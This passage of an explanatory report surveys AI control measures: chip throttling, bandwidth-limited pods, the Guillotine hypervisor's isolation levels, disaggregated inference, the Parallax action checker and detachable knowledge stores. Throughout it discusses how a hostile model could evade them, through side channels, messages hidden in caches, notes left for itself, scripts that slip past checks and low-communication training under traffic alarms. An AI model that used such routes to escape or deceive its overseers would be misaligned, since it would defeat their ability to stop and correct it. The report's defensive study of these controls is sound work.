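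Ma and Forzani also ran six ordinary GPU programs, from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The L2 controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language models. The shared-memory control was nearly as selective, but it also slowed a program that simulates waves on a three-dimensional grid. Physicists and engineers run many programs of that type, so this could matter in practice. Switching off some of the cores instead slowed almost everything. Ma and Forzani used sample programs at their default settings and tested no other kinds of AI. The controls also slow harmless language models as well as dangerous ones on the same chip.

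### Whether a slower model is a safer one

The design assumes that a slower model is less dangerous. Ma and Forzani define capability as a combination of the quality of a model's output and the number of tokens it produces per second. Under throttling, a model must either take longer to do equally good work or be replaced by a smaller, weaker model that runs faster. To support the assumption, they point out that US export controls and the EU AI Act use computing power as a proxy for risk. But the EU's threshold counts the operations used in training, which indicates how capable a model might be but doesn't measure how fast a finished copy runs. The study didn't test whether slower models do less harm.

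A few examples show where the assumption holds. Suppose throttling cuts a model from 50 tokens per second to 10:

- A command of 20 tokens that deletes a database takes 2 seconds instead of 0.4.
- Instructions for making a weapon, 2,000 tokens long, take 200 seconds instead of 40.
- A break-in that needs ten hours of the model's work takes 50 hours, so the defenders gain 40.

The delay is useful only in the last case, and only if somebody is watching. It would also be shorter if the model spent part of its time waiting for other programs, because the controls were designed to spare other software and hardly slow it. If running tools took up half of the ten hours, the break-in would take 30 hours. If the model had already started a program to copy files, the copying could continue at full speed even while the model itself was drastically slowed.

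Speed is a reasonable proxy for danger when the harm takes a lot of work, as with a long cyberattack or a large fraud campaign, but a poor one when a single short answer or command is enough. Even after an 80% cut, a system may still be fast. The server with eight H100s described earlier could generate at most about 1,030 tokens per second, and a fifth of that is still many times faster than a person can read.

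### Deciding when to throttle

Ma and Forzani leave open how anyone would detect dangerous behavior and who would order the throttling. They mention that a detector could be built into the chip, which would depend on advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They also mention that a trusted outside authority could send a signed command, much like the signed permissions that Petrie's off-switches use. Checking the signature would probably take longer than the throttling.

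People would respond far more slowly than these controls. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking an alarm is more than 30 million times as long as the slowest control takes to settle. The microsecond response would matter only with an automatic detector, and nobody knows how to build one that reliably recognizes a model's intentions.

A model or a human attacker might also block an outside command to slow a chip. Petrie's off-switches avoid this problem by requiring regular permission for the chip to keep running. A throttle could work the same way, keeping the chip slow by default and requiring signed permission for full speed. If the connection failed, the chip would slow down rather than stop, which would be less disruptive.

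### Chips that work only in fixed groups

An owner can make up for throttling by using more chips. Five servers at a fifth of their normal speed can together generate about as much text as one at full speed. A limit on how many chips can work together would not prevent this, because each server can run its own copy of the model. It would, however, make it hard to combine thousands of chips for one training run.

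Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed such a limit, called a "fixed set", in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, describe how it could work. A manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each one to exchange data at high speed only with the others in the pod. Connections outside the pod are very slow. The chips regularly check for new firmware or additional chips, and disable themselves if they find an unauthorized change.

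A more flexible version would give every chip a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many other chips it may connect to. Two chips would check each other's identity before exchanging data. A regulator could raise the cap for an owner with permission to train a large model and lower it afterward. This would suit a licensing system better than fixed-size pods, but an attacker who forged the regulator's authorization could also raise the cap.

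It is unclear which part of the system should enforce the limit. Software that manages a whole cluster can monitor every connection, but the cluster's owner controls that software. A chip or network switch is harder to tamper with but can monitor only the devices connected to it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that each chip could encrypt everything it sends to other chips, with keys given only to members of an approved group. Nvidia's H100 would need extra circuits to encrypt its links to other GPUs, but the newer Blackwell chips already have them if Nvidia's claims are right.

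Two practical problems remain. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, so a pod needs a secure way to accept replacements. An attacker also might not have to break every chip's lock. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different texts and then average their results, so a few compromised chips could carry those averages between pods.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a way to limit how many chips already in use can work together. Special network equipment would link about 128 chips into a pod at 400 gigabits per second or more, and restrict traffic outside the pod to around 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and cameras would check the cables, and a metal enclosure around each pod would block hidden radio links. The inspectors would not need to see the owner's software, data or weights. The *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* lists fixed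 sets of chips and bandwidth limits among possible ways to make exported chips less useful in restricted regions or for prohibited purposes.

The size of the pod determines what an owner can train inside it. By the formula given earlier, 128 H100s at half their peak speed would take about 250 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so a single pod could not train a frontier model. But in about three months they would reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. Smaller pods would prevent this but would make large models slower and more expensive to run.

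### How a slow link hinders training

When several pods train one model, each holds a full copy and processes different text. After every step, the pods exchange their gradients and average them. The time this takes follows from the size of the gradients:

time per exchange = size of the gradients ÷ bandwidth of the outside link

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) propose an interconnect limit of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and they assume each training step would otherwise take about 10 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, the model's gradients come to 1.342 TB, so exchanging them once under the limit would take 15.5 days. A training run needs thousands of steps, and even 1,000 would take more than 40 years.

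Inference needs far less traffic between pods because only users' prompts and the model's answers cross the link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy GPU handles up to about 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes each, so a pod of 128 such GPUs would need about 2.6 megabytes per second. That is more than their own limit and about 20 times the 1 megabit per second in the earlier proposal, so a regulator might have to relax both limits for the busiest services. There is plenty of room to do so, since each exchange of gradients would still take six days at that speed.

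A slow link also makes a model harder to steal. Copying Mistral Large 4's 525 GB of compressed weights at 1 megabyte per second would take six days, even if the thief used the whole link. Companies therefore already have a reason to limit outgoing traffic, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic includes such limits in its security measures.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026 on two servers with two A100s each. Software on the servers measured the traffic between them every 15 seconds. Ordinary training of two small language models produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. A language model answering questions produced about 10 kilobytes per second, some 200,000 times less. Image generation came closest to the 1-megabyte limit, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes. Video generation produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute.

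The test shows that the difference is easy to measure when the owner is honest. It doesn't show that the limit would withstand an attack, because the software ran on the owner's machines, and the owner could have falsified its reports. Short bursts between two measurements could also go undetected until a separate alarm for total traffic went off at 2 GB per hour. A physical limit in the network equipment would avoid both problems. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, built a prototype in 2026 that limits traffic with separate network processors.

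### Training with less communication

Researchers have been reducing the traffic that training needs, mainly so that developers can combine distant data centers. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps before the groups exchange and average their changes.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried to evade their own limit with DiLoCo. It cut traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues. This spreads out the traffic and makes spikes a less reliable warning sign. A hard limit on bandwidth would still slow the process, because training speed also depends on the total amount of data exchanged.

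The table applies these methods to DeepSeek-R1, with a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second. The slowdown is the sending time divided by the calculating time, assuming that the pods keep calculating while they send data. In the last row, each pod sends only the largest 1% of its changes, assuming that each change takes two bytes, including its position.

| Method | Data per exchange | Calculation between exchanges | Time to send | Slowdown |
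|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,342 GB | 10 seconds | 15.5 days | 134,000 times |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 1,342 GB | 83 minutes | 15.5 days | 270 times |
| Same, rounded to 4 bits | 336 GB | 83 minutes | 3.9 days | 67 times |
| Same, largest 1% only | 13 GB | 83 minutes | 3.7 hours | 2.7 times |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* aims for a slowdown of about 100 times. DiLoCo might defeat a limit of 1 megabyte per second if combined with strong compression, but not on its own. The last row is optimistic, since each saving can make the model learn less well, and a method that works for a small model may not work for one this large. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they don't know whether a dangerous training run is possible with much less traffic than in their test. At the stricter limit of 1 megabit per second, the slowdown in the last row would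 be about 21 times, but the busiest inference services would also suffer.

Memory is another obstacle to training. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a copy of DeepSeek-R1 would take 10.7 TB, but a pod of 128 H100s has only 10.2 TB. Newer chips have more memory, so a regulator would have to reduce the number of chips per pod as memory grew.

Some training would fit within the limit even without DiLoCo. In reinforcement learning, the pods would mostly send out the model's attempts at a task, which are ordinary text. Sending a full set of updated weights back to each pod would take 15.5 days, which makes frequent updates impractical. But a developer who trained only a 1 GB adapter could send each new version in 17 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave the question of how much a model could improve this way to future work.

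At 1 megabit per second, Mistral Large 4 would take seven weeks to load, so the earlier proposal lets operators switch briefly to the fast link, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also use that time to exchange their changes, though they would have to train separately for about 17,000 steps between exchanges. To prevent this, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending all weights through a server that the inspectors trust, which would check that the model is approved before passing it on.

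## Putting processors, memory and controls in separate machines

A trusted server at the edge of a pod can check only what enters and leaves the pod. Guillotine, a design by Mickens and colleagues, also puts a supervisor inside the AI server, between the model and every device the model uses. Guillotine is the fullest published plan for keeping a model separate from its controls.

Guillotine is a hypervisor, a program that confines other software to part of a computer. Cloud companies use hypervisors to let many customers share one machine. On ordinary processors, the hypervisor and the programs it confines take turns on the same cores and leave data in the same caches. A program can sometimes infer what another program is doing from how long its own memory reads take, a leak known as a side channel. Mickens and colleagues want to prevent a malicious model from using such leaks to study the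 hypervisor and learn how to escape.

### Separate cores, supervised ports

Guillotine therefore has two kinds of CPU core. Model cores run only the model's program, and hypervisor cores run only the supervising software. Each kind has its own caches as well as its own main memory. The model can't reach its supervisor's memory, but through private connections a hypervisor core can:

- pause a model core, run it one step at a time or cut its power;
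- read and change the memory of a paused core;
- set an alarm for when the model touches a chosen part of memory;
- erase leftover data in the core's caches, where a model might hide messages to itself;
- lock the model's memory so that the model cannot add new program code.

The lock should keep a model from rewriting its own program to become more capable. But if an interpreter such as Python's is already loaded, the model can write a script for it to run, and the lock wouldn't stop this because the processor treats the script as data. The supervisors would have to keep interpreters off the model cores.

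A model core can't reach a disk, a network or even a GPU directly. Each request goes through four steps:

1. The model's program writes the request in a small area of memory that both kinds of core can reach.
2. It sends a hypervisor core an interrupt, a signal that calls for attention.
3. The hypervisor core reads the request and decides whether it is reasonable.
4. If it is, the hypervisor core operates the device itself, puts the result in the shared area and signals the model core.

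Mickens and colleagues call each of these channels a port. The hypervisor grants ports for particular devices and can log everything that passes through them. A hardware filter limits how often the model can send interrupts, so the model can't overwhelm the hypervisor.

The ports could be slow. GPUs do most of the computation in inference, and the program that runs a model sends them a stream of commands. If it sends 500 for each token and the hypervisor takes 10 microseconds to check each one, the checks would add 5 milliseconds per token, which alone would limit a single user to 200 tokens per second. Grouping commands would reduce the delay but give the hypervisor more to check at once. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run but give no estimate. They suggest that the law compensate owners by reducing their liability if a model does harm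 anyway.

Each Guillotine machine identifies itself to other computers with a certificate from a regulator and refuses connections from other Guillotine machines. This rule should stop models from working together to improve one another. But a frontier model may need more than one server, and companies often choose to divide inference between servers. The rule would need an exception for machines that run parts of the same model, and a regulator would have to make sure nobody used it to connect different models.

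### Six levels of isolation

Guillotine restricts the model in steps. The last three levels use physical switches or destruction.

| Level | What happens | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its supervised ports | Not needed |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or logs more | Change the settings |
| Severed | The hypervisor closes every port but leaves the model's cores on | Reopen the ports |
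| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The system also damages the cables | Replace them by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or electromagnetic pulses destroy the equipment | None |

An electromechanical switch breaks a connection by moving a metal contact or a plug, so no signal can cross the gap until something moves the part back. Mickens and colleagues don't specify which switches to use. A contact that stays closed only while current flows would fit the fail-safe principle, because it springs open when the current fails.

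The severed level is sometimes a better choice than cutting the power. The model can no longer reach anything outside, but investigators can still read its memory or feed it simulated inputs to see how it responds. Going offline erases working memory and much of that evidence. However, the severed level relies on the hypervisor to keep the ports closed, so it would be a poor choice if the hypervisor might be compromised.

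The hypervisor can raise the isolation level but not lower it. Only the control console, a separate computer with its own wires to the hypervisor cores, can lower it, and five of its seven administrators have to agree. Three are enough to raise it. A model would therefore have to manipulate five administrators to loosen a restriction or block a new one. The weakness is that three votes are also enough for the last two levels, so any three administrators could have the equipment destroyed. A higher threshold for irreversible steps would be sensible.

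Someone or something still has to detect when the model misbehaves. Guillotine includes a detector but treats it as a black box for others to supply, and the whole design depends on its judgments being correct.

The paper reports no prototype, but some parts of the design exist in other products. Apple's devices lock program memory in a similar way, and companies sell security modules that require several people's approval. Researchers have also produced small hypervisors with mathematical proofs that rule out whole classes of bugs. Nobody has shown that these parts work together in a system running a large model.

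### Prompt on one server, answer on another

Guillotine divides a model from its supervisor. AI companies already divide the model's own work between machines, through disaggregated inference. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes this arrangement as the industry standard, which DeepSeek and Gemini use at production scale. A request passes through the system like this:

1. A scheduler chooses one server for prefill and another for decode. Both already hold the model's weights.
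2. The prefill server processes the prompt and produces the key-value cache.
3. It sends the cache over the network to the decode server.
4. The decode server uses the cache and its own copy of the weights to generate the answer.

The cache travels only from prefill to decode, and the usual protocol has no way to send it back. This one-way flow is a software convention rather than a security barrier, because the network underneath carries data both ways.

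### What the transfer costs

*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports the cache size and prefill time for an internal Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. The last column of the table is the cache size divided by the speed of a 100-gigabit link used only by that request.

| Prompt (thousands of tokens) | Size of cache | Prefill on eight H200s | Time to send |
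|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 GB | 0.44 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 8 | 0.32 GB | 0.72 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 32 | 0.74 GB | 1.84 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 128 | 2.43 GB | 7.40 seconds | 0.19 seconds |

Moonshot's model has an unusually small cache because the data stored in most of its layers doesn't grow with the prompt. With a 32,000-token prompt, MiniMax-M2.5, which lacks such layers, produces cache almost 19 times as fast on the same hardware. A group of 512 H200s running it would need an outgoing connection of 3.8 terabits per second, so in practice both stages have to be in one data center.

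Moonshot considered splitting the work of running its own model between two sites. It calculated that 32 H200s could process the longer prompts at one site and send the caches to 64 slower H20s at the other, using on average 13% of a 100-gigabit link. Together they would handle 54% more requests than 96 H20s at a single site. Much of that gain comes from the better chips, and at equal cost the gain is about 15%. These results come from modelling the system with measured cache sizes and prefill times.

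How long a user waits also depends on the software. Moonshot's Mooncake system sends each layer's cache while the prefill server is still working on later layers, so the transfer can add no delay. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), a common connector for the program vLLM instead fetches the cache after prefill ends, so the whole transfer delays the first word of the answer.

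Even inside a single server, the delay can be large. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) tested vLLM on eight AMD MI300X chips, four for each stage, and found that the transfer had an average overhead of 1.4 times for throughput and 1.9 times for the time to the first token. The overhead was usually greater for short prompts, because their prefill ended too soon to hide much of the transfer. In tests with three models, *SmartGen* (2026) found that the bigger caches of larger models raised the transfer time by a factor of 1.3 and made it harder to hide. SmartGen addresses this by sending the most important cache entries during prefill.

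The limits on pod traffic in the previous section would rule out most of this. At 1 megabyte per second, the cache for a 32,000-token prompt would take about 12 minutes to cross from one pod to another. Both stages would have to run inside the same pod, where the links are fast.

### Products built for speed and cost

Companies that sell disaggregated systems promise more output for the same electricity. In November 2026, Cerebras announced that it was using AMD GPUs to process prompts and its own wafer-sized chips to generate the answers. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that the combination produced five times as many tokens per megawatt as Cerebras chips alone, at the same speed for each user. The figure is the company's own and comes from one service running one open model. The announcement doesn't state how long it takes to transfer data between the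 two kinds of chip.

Amazon had announced a similar pairing in March, using its Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras systems for decode, according to Amazon's *AWS and Cerebras collaboration aims to set a new standard*. Nvidia and Cerebras have also announced a multiyear collaboration on disaggregated inference.

These products show that machines from different manufacturers can share the work on a single request and still be fast enough to sell, though none of the products is a safety device. A safety designer could put a switch at the boundary between the machines, but the engineers who built it wanted the service to survive faults. In Moonshot's two-site design, for example, the site that generates answers can also process prompts, and the scheduler sends it more of them when the link between the sites is congested. If someone cut that link, the site could keep running alone with less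 capacity.

### Shared memory pools

Some services also keep caches in a pool that many servers share. Moonshot's is spread over the ordinary memory and solid-state drives of all the machines in a cluster. When a new prompt begins with text the system has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, a server can fetch the matching cache and calculate only the rest. A central manager tracks where each piece is.

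A memory pool is the closest thing in commercial use to a detachable hardware memory, but it holds little that the service can't replace. If an operator disconnected it, the servers would process the prompts again. By Moonshot's figures, eight H200s take 7.4 seconds to do this for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Users would notice the delay, and the company would need more chips to handle the same traffic, but the model would keep all its abilities.

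Pools and transfers also mean that a conversation isn't tied to one machine. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* notes that Mooncake and DeepSeek choose a decode server for each turn of a conversation based on how busy the servers are. Disconnecting one decode server might interrupt an answer, but the next turn would go to another server.

### Keeping the weights on another machine

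Disconnecting the weights would disrupt a model far more than disconnecting the cache. But a server normally loads its weights once and keeps them in the accelerators' memory, so if an operator unplugged the storage system they were loaded from, a running model would continue until its next restart.

Breaking the link would stop the model immediately only if the accelerators had to read the weights over it for every token. Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits uses 26 GB of weights per token. A 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 GB per second, so one user would get a token about every two seconds. Each server at Moonshot's decode site has a connection eight times as fast, which would allow nearly four tokens per second. That might be fast enough for a model under close supervision, but it would be too slow to sell as a normal service.

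Sending intermediate results takes far less bandwidth. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which reads the cache, and a feed-forward part, which contains most of the weights in many large models. Nvidia describes a system in which its Vera Rubin GPUs hold the cache and calculate attention, while separate racks of Groq 3 LPX chips calculate the feed-forward parts. For each token, the racks exchange a short list of numbers at every layer with full attention. Nvidia's speeds for the paired racks are projections. The independent test it cites measured 3,431 tokens per second, but on a much smaller model running on the LPX chips alone.

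This split requires the racks to be close together. If a model has 60 such layers and each sends data to the other rack and back, every token takes 120 crossings. At 1,000 tokens per second for one user, that leaves about 8 microseconds per crossing, even if the chips calculated instantly. A signal in optical fiber covers less than 2 km in that time.

Cutting the connection between such racks would stop an answer in the middle of a token if neither rack could finish the work alone. Nvidia's arrangement doesn't meet that condition, because its GPU racks also handle prefill. Prefill uses every layer, so those racks presumably hold the complete model and could continue more slowly. A fail-safe version would have to split prefill in the same way and prevent anyone from loading the missing weights onto the GPUs. It would lose some of the efficiency that makes the split attractive.

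### What a cut stops and what it leaves

The effect of a cut depends on which connection the operator breaks.

| Connection | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The service's link to the internet | New requests, delivery of answers and the model's online actions | Calculation inside the data center |
| Prefill to decode | Answers to new prompts, unless decode servers can process prompts too | Answers whose cache has already arrived |
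| Servers to the memory pool | Reuse of earlier caches | The whole service, more slowly |
| Racks that hold different layers | Every answer, if neither rack has the full model | Nothing until the link returns |
| Power to the accelerators | All their calculations | Storage and other machines with their own power |

A shutdown does not have to destroy the current conversation. The cache in an accelerator's memory is lost when the power is cut, but the text usually exists in the service's database or on the user's device, and a server can rebuild the cache from it. Caches pooled on solid-state drives survive without power. A chat user might therefore lose only the last few sentences. An agent might lose its place halfway through changing someone's files, which could be harder to repair.

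The weights also survive a loss of power. The accelerators lose their copy, but the file they loaded it from remains in storage. A storage system that delivers 10 GB per second could reload the 525 GB of Mistral Large 4 in less than a minute. An operator who wants the model to stay off has to lock that file as well, for instance by withholding the key to encrypted weights. Model-specific chips like the HC1 don't need such a file.

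An agent's saved notes are normally stored in a database or ordinary files, so cutting power to the accelerators or disconnecting prefill from decode would not affect them. When the agent restarted, it could still read them, including any instructions it had left for itself. Operators should therefore inspect the notes before they reconnect anything.

Copies of the model on other machines would keep running. A popular service runs many copies at once, so an emergency switch has to reach all of them. Even Guillotine's immolation level destroys only the copies in one place, so a backup stored elsewhere would survive.

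### Separating the model from the program that acts

The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella's AI safety plan* (2026) reports that in 2026 software isolation failed during tests at several AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Some designers respond by assuming that the model will turn against its operators and preventing it from carrying out actions itself.

An independent researcher, Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, applies this idea to agents on ordinary computers and provides a working open-source program. Parallax divides an agent into two processes, which the operating system keeps apart. The reasoning process runs the agent and has no access to files, the network or the command line. It can only propose actions to the other process, which checks each proposal and carries out those it accepts. The checks become slower and more flexible as they go on:

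- Fixed rules settle clear cases, such as allowing the agent to read an ordinary file or forbidding changes to system settings.
- Pattern matching and a small trained classifier look for known tricks, such as disguised commands.
- A separate language model judges doubtful cases, up to 100 times a day by default. It receives no part of the agent's conversation, which makes it harder to manipulate but also less able to tell what an action is for.
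- A person decides any case that remains, and five minutes without a reply counts as a refusal.

If one of the checks crashes, the system blocks the action. Parallax also labels sensitive data to detect a harmful series of harmless-looking steps. For example, an agent might read a password file, put the password into a web address and visit it. Because the label stays with the password, the system blocks the final step.

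To test the checks, Fokou bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful actions straight to the checks, as if the model were completely compromised. The default settings blocked 277 and, in a separate test, allowed all 50 legitimate actions. The three harmful actions that got through were deleting a temporary file, sending a message to a plausible-looking web address and running a command that lists a computer's settings. A stricter configuration blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions, which would make it very hard to work with. When the classifier or the second language model had to decide, the check typically took about two seconds.

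The default result of 277 out of 280 probably overstates how well Parallax would handle attacks that Fokou hadn't seen, because he found gaps in early tests and added rules to close them before reporting the final figures. The test of 50 legitimate actions was also too small to prove that false alarms are rare. It produced none, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Fokou acknowledges a more serious gap in Parallax, which checks the command that runs a script but doesn't analyze the script itself. A compromised agent could save a harmful script as an ordinary file and then ask to run it. Refusing all scripts isn't practical, because writing and running them is much of what a coding agent does.

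Parallax and Guillotine would complement each other. Guillotine doesn't specify how a hypervisor core decides whether a request is reasonable, and checks like Fokou's could help it decide. Parallax runs both of its processes under one operating system, so a flaw in that system could let the model out, whereas Guillotine's separate cores and memory don't depend on a shared operating system. Fokou suggests separating the two processes with a hypervisor when Parallax is used in critical infrastructure.

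Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for a similar division in a post on X on October 10, 2026. He wrote that companies should assume a model is compromised from the start and separate it from its harness, the program that organizes its work. The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI* quotes his summary: "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it." He also asked for every meaningful action to be recorded without relying on the model's own account. The press reports describe principles rather than a technical design. Microsoft supplies AI models and infrastructure to other companies, so it might well profit if customers bought their controls separately from their models.

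Nadella wants an authorized person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. With a separate harness, that person can block the model's next action and leave the model running for investigators to question. Undoing its earlier actions is harder. Parallax saves a copy of a file before the agent changes or deletes it, so the user can restore the file, but it can't recall an email the agent already sent.

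## Keeping knowledge outside the reasoning model

A supervisor like Parallax can block an agent's actions, but a model can also do harm just by answering a question, such as how to make a virus more contagious. Training the model to refuse such questions leaves the knowledge in its weights, and anyone who steals or downloads the weights can get at it. Some researchers therefore propose storing a model's facts apart from its reasoning, so that an operator could inspect the dangerous ones, withhold them from most users or remove them. Eric Drexler made an early version of this argument in his 2021 report on quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs).

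### Recall and reasoning in ordinary models

The easiest way to separate knowledge from reasoning would be to find the facts in a finished model and remove them, which works only if recall and reasoning use different parts of the model. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. They gave it 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, and recorded which layers and smaller components were more active for each kind. Disabling the recall components lowered accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the reasoning components lowered it by 14% on reasoning questions and 3% on recall questions. Disabling other components as a control lowered it by 2% on both.

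This is weak evidence that recall and reasoning happen in separate parts of the model. With 30 questions of each kind, a drop of 15% is at most four or five questions, and the model kept most of its recall. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly support recall and later ones reasoning, but they list layers 1 and 2 as consistently specialized for reasoning and layers 17, 19 and 25 for recall. In their abstract they report the pattern in three families of models, but in their methods they describe tests on one.

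Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that adjusting a trained model's weights to erase chosen facts tends to erase related ones too. They attribute this to ordinary training, which mixes facts together in the same parameters.

Erasure can also be superficial. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) made chess models unlearn how to respond to check. When ordinary training resumed, without teaching any replies to check, the models regained most of the skill within 12 steps. Models that had never learned it hardly changed. Removing knowledge from a finished model therefore looks unreliable, and the more promising designs separate it during training.

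### Looking facts up in a database

Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to look up specific facts instead of memorizing them. One of their examples is a sentence about Napoleon's birth. The general knowledge that people have mothers and birthplaces helps a model with many other sentences, so it belongs in the weights. The exact date and town are useful in very few, so they go into an external knowledge store, as entries of this form:

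(entity, relation) → value

For example, (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. The method has four steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learns from these examples and marks the facts in the whole training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million database entries.
2. The software inserts a lookup command and the value from the database wherever the text uses one of these facts.
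3. During training, the model learns to write the command and the surrounding text. Its errors on the returned value don't count, so training doesn't push it to memorize the value.
4. When the finished model writes a lookup command, the software finds the closest match in the database and adds the value to the text. The model continues from there.

Retrieval-augmented generation, by contrast, leaves the model free to memorize the same facts.

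The largest of these models had 382 million parameters. When it wrote short biographies, a trusted source supported 31.9% of its statements, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. The lookup models also did about as well as ordinary ones on five tests of language understanding, so moving facts out of the weights didn't noticeably harm their other abilities.

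Disconnecting the database cut the score for biographies to 12.8%. In a second test, in which models completed a sentence with a missing fact, the score fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, while the ordinary model scored 52.0%. The disconnected model could still supply about three-quarters as many facts as the ordinary one. Some may have been easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights, so an operator couldn't assume that disconnecting the database leaves the model without the facts.

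The researchers also tested permanent deletion on a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Using a model with a billion parameters, they deleted the database entries behind 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never seen those facts, and scores on everything else stayed the same. The best conventional unlearning method they compared made the model lose some of its other abilities.

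The benchmark doesn't measure resistance to retraining, and an attacker with a copy of the deleted entries could put them back. Invented authors are also an easy case, because nothing else in the training text mentions them. Real facts appear in many places and wordings, so the marking step may miss some. The format suits names and dates, but instructions for growing a pathogen are a long procedure with many conditions. Zhao and colleagues say that extending the method to such knowledge is still a challenge.

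### Detachable blocks of parameters

A database entry is text that anyone can read. Other designs store facts as parameters, which hold more kinds of knowledge but are much harder to inspect. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple combine a small "anchor" model with a much larger bank of memory parameters. The anchor is meant to hold common knowledge and reasoning, and the bank to hold rarer facts:

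1. Software sorts 3.2 billion training documents by topic into 16 groups. It divides each group into 16 smaller ones and repeats this twice more, which gives 65,536 groups at the lowest level.
2. Groups get their own blocks of parameters. A designer can leave out the blocks at some levels to save space.
3. For each training document, the software attaches the blocks for its topic to the anchor. A block therefore learns only from documents on related subjects.
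4. When a user asks a question, the software finds the matching groups and attaches their blocks in the same way.

An anchor model with 160 million parameters drew on a memory bank of 4.6 billion, using 18 million (about 0.4%) at a time. This raised its average score on knowledge-heavy tests from 34.1% to 40.3%, about the same as an ordinary model more than twice its size. The effect was greatest for rare facts. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic number for 17% of the least-mentioned chemical elements, and adding memory blocks raised this to 83%.

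Because each block belongs to a topic, an owner could delete a block, or publish the anchor and restrict access to certain blocks. Pouransari and colleagues suggest both, but say this is not their focus and that their results on blocking memories are preliminary. The anchor is a likely source of leaks because, if it trains on every document, it can pick up some of the rare facts. In several experiments, the team attached memories to an anchor they had already trained and frozen, so deleting the memories would not remove what the anchor had learned by itself. Automatic sorting also determines the topics, and it might spread one dangerous subject over many blocks.

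Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), at DeepSeek and Peking University, tested a detachable memory in a much larger model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* describes this memory, Engram, as a table of parameters that the model looks up as it processes text. A fixed formula turns the last few tokens into addresses in the table. The model retrieves the entries at those addresses and adds them to its calculation, giving less weight to any that don't fit the context. It then needs less computation to recognize familiar names and phrases.

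Engram's addresses depend only on the text, so a server can fetch entries before the model needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in the server's ordinary memory, outside the accelerators, which slowed the system by less than 3%. Reading all of a model's active weights over a network for every token would slow it much more.

A model with Engram and 27 billion total parameters outperformed an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used the same amount of computation. It scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues explain that the table relieves the model's early layers of routine work, which leaves more layers free for reasoning. But moving too many parameters from the experts into the table made the model worse, because stored patterns can't replace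 calculation.

The gain in reasoning makes Engram less suitable as a fail-safe. A model that has learned to rely on the table would probably reason worse without it, so an operator couldn't disconnect the table and expect to lose only facts. Deleting one subject, such as virology, would also be difficult because the table's addresses correspond to short sequences of words, not topics, and unrelated sequences can share an entry.

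### Weights reserved for one subject

Gradient routing leaves the knowledge in the model but confines it to weights that the developer can delete. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. In ordinary training, the gradient from each example can change any weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so examples on a chosen subject alter only the weights reserved for that subject.

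Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a model with 254 million parameters. They trained it on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. The training software treated articles in three ways:

- **Labeled as biology.** The whole model processes the article, but only the reserved weights change.
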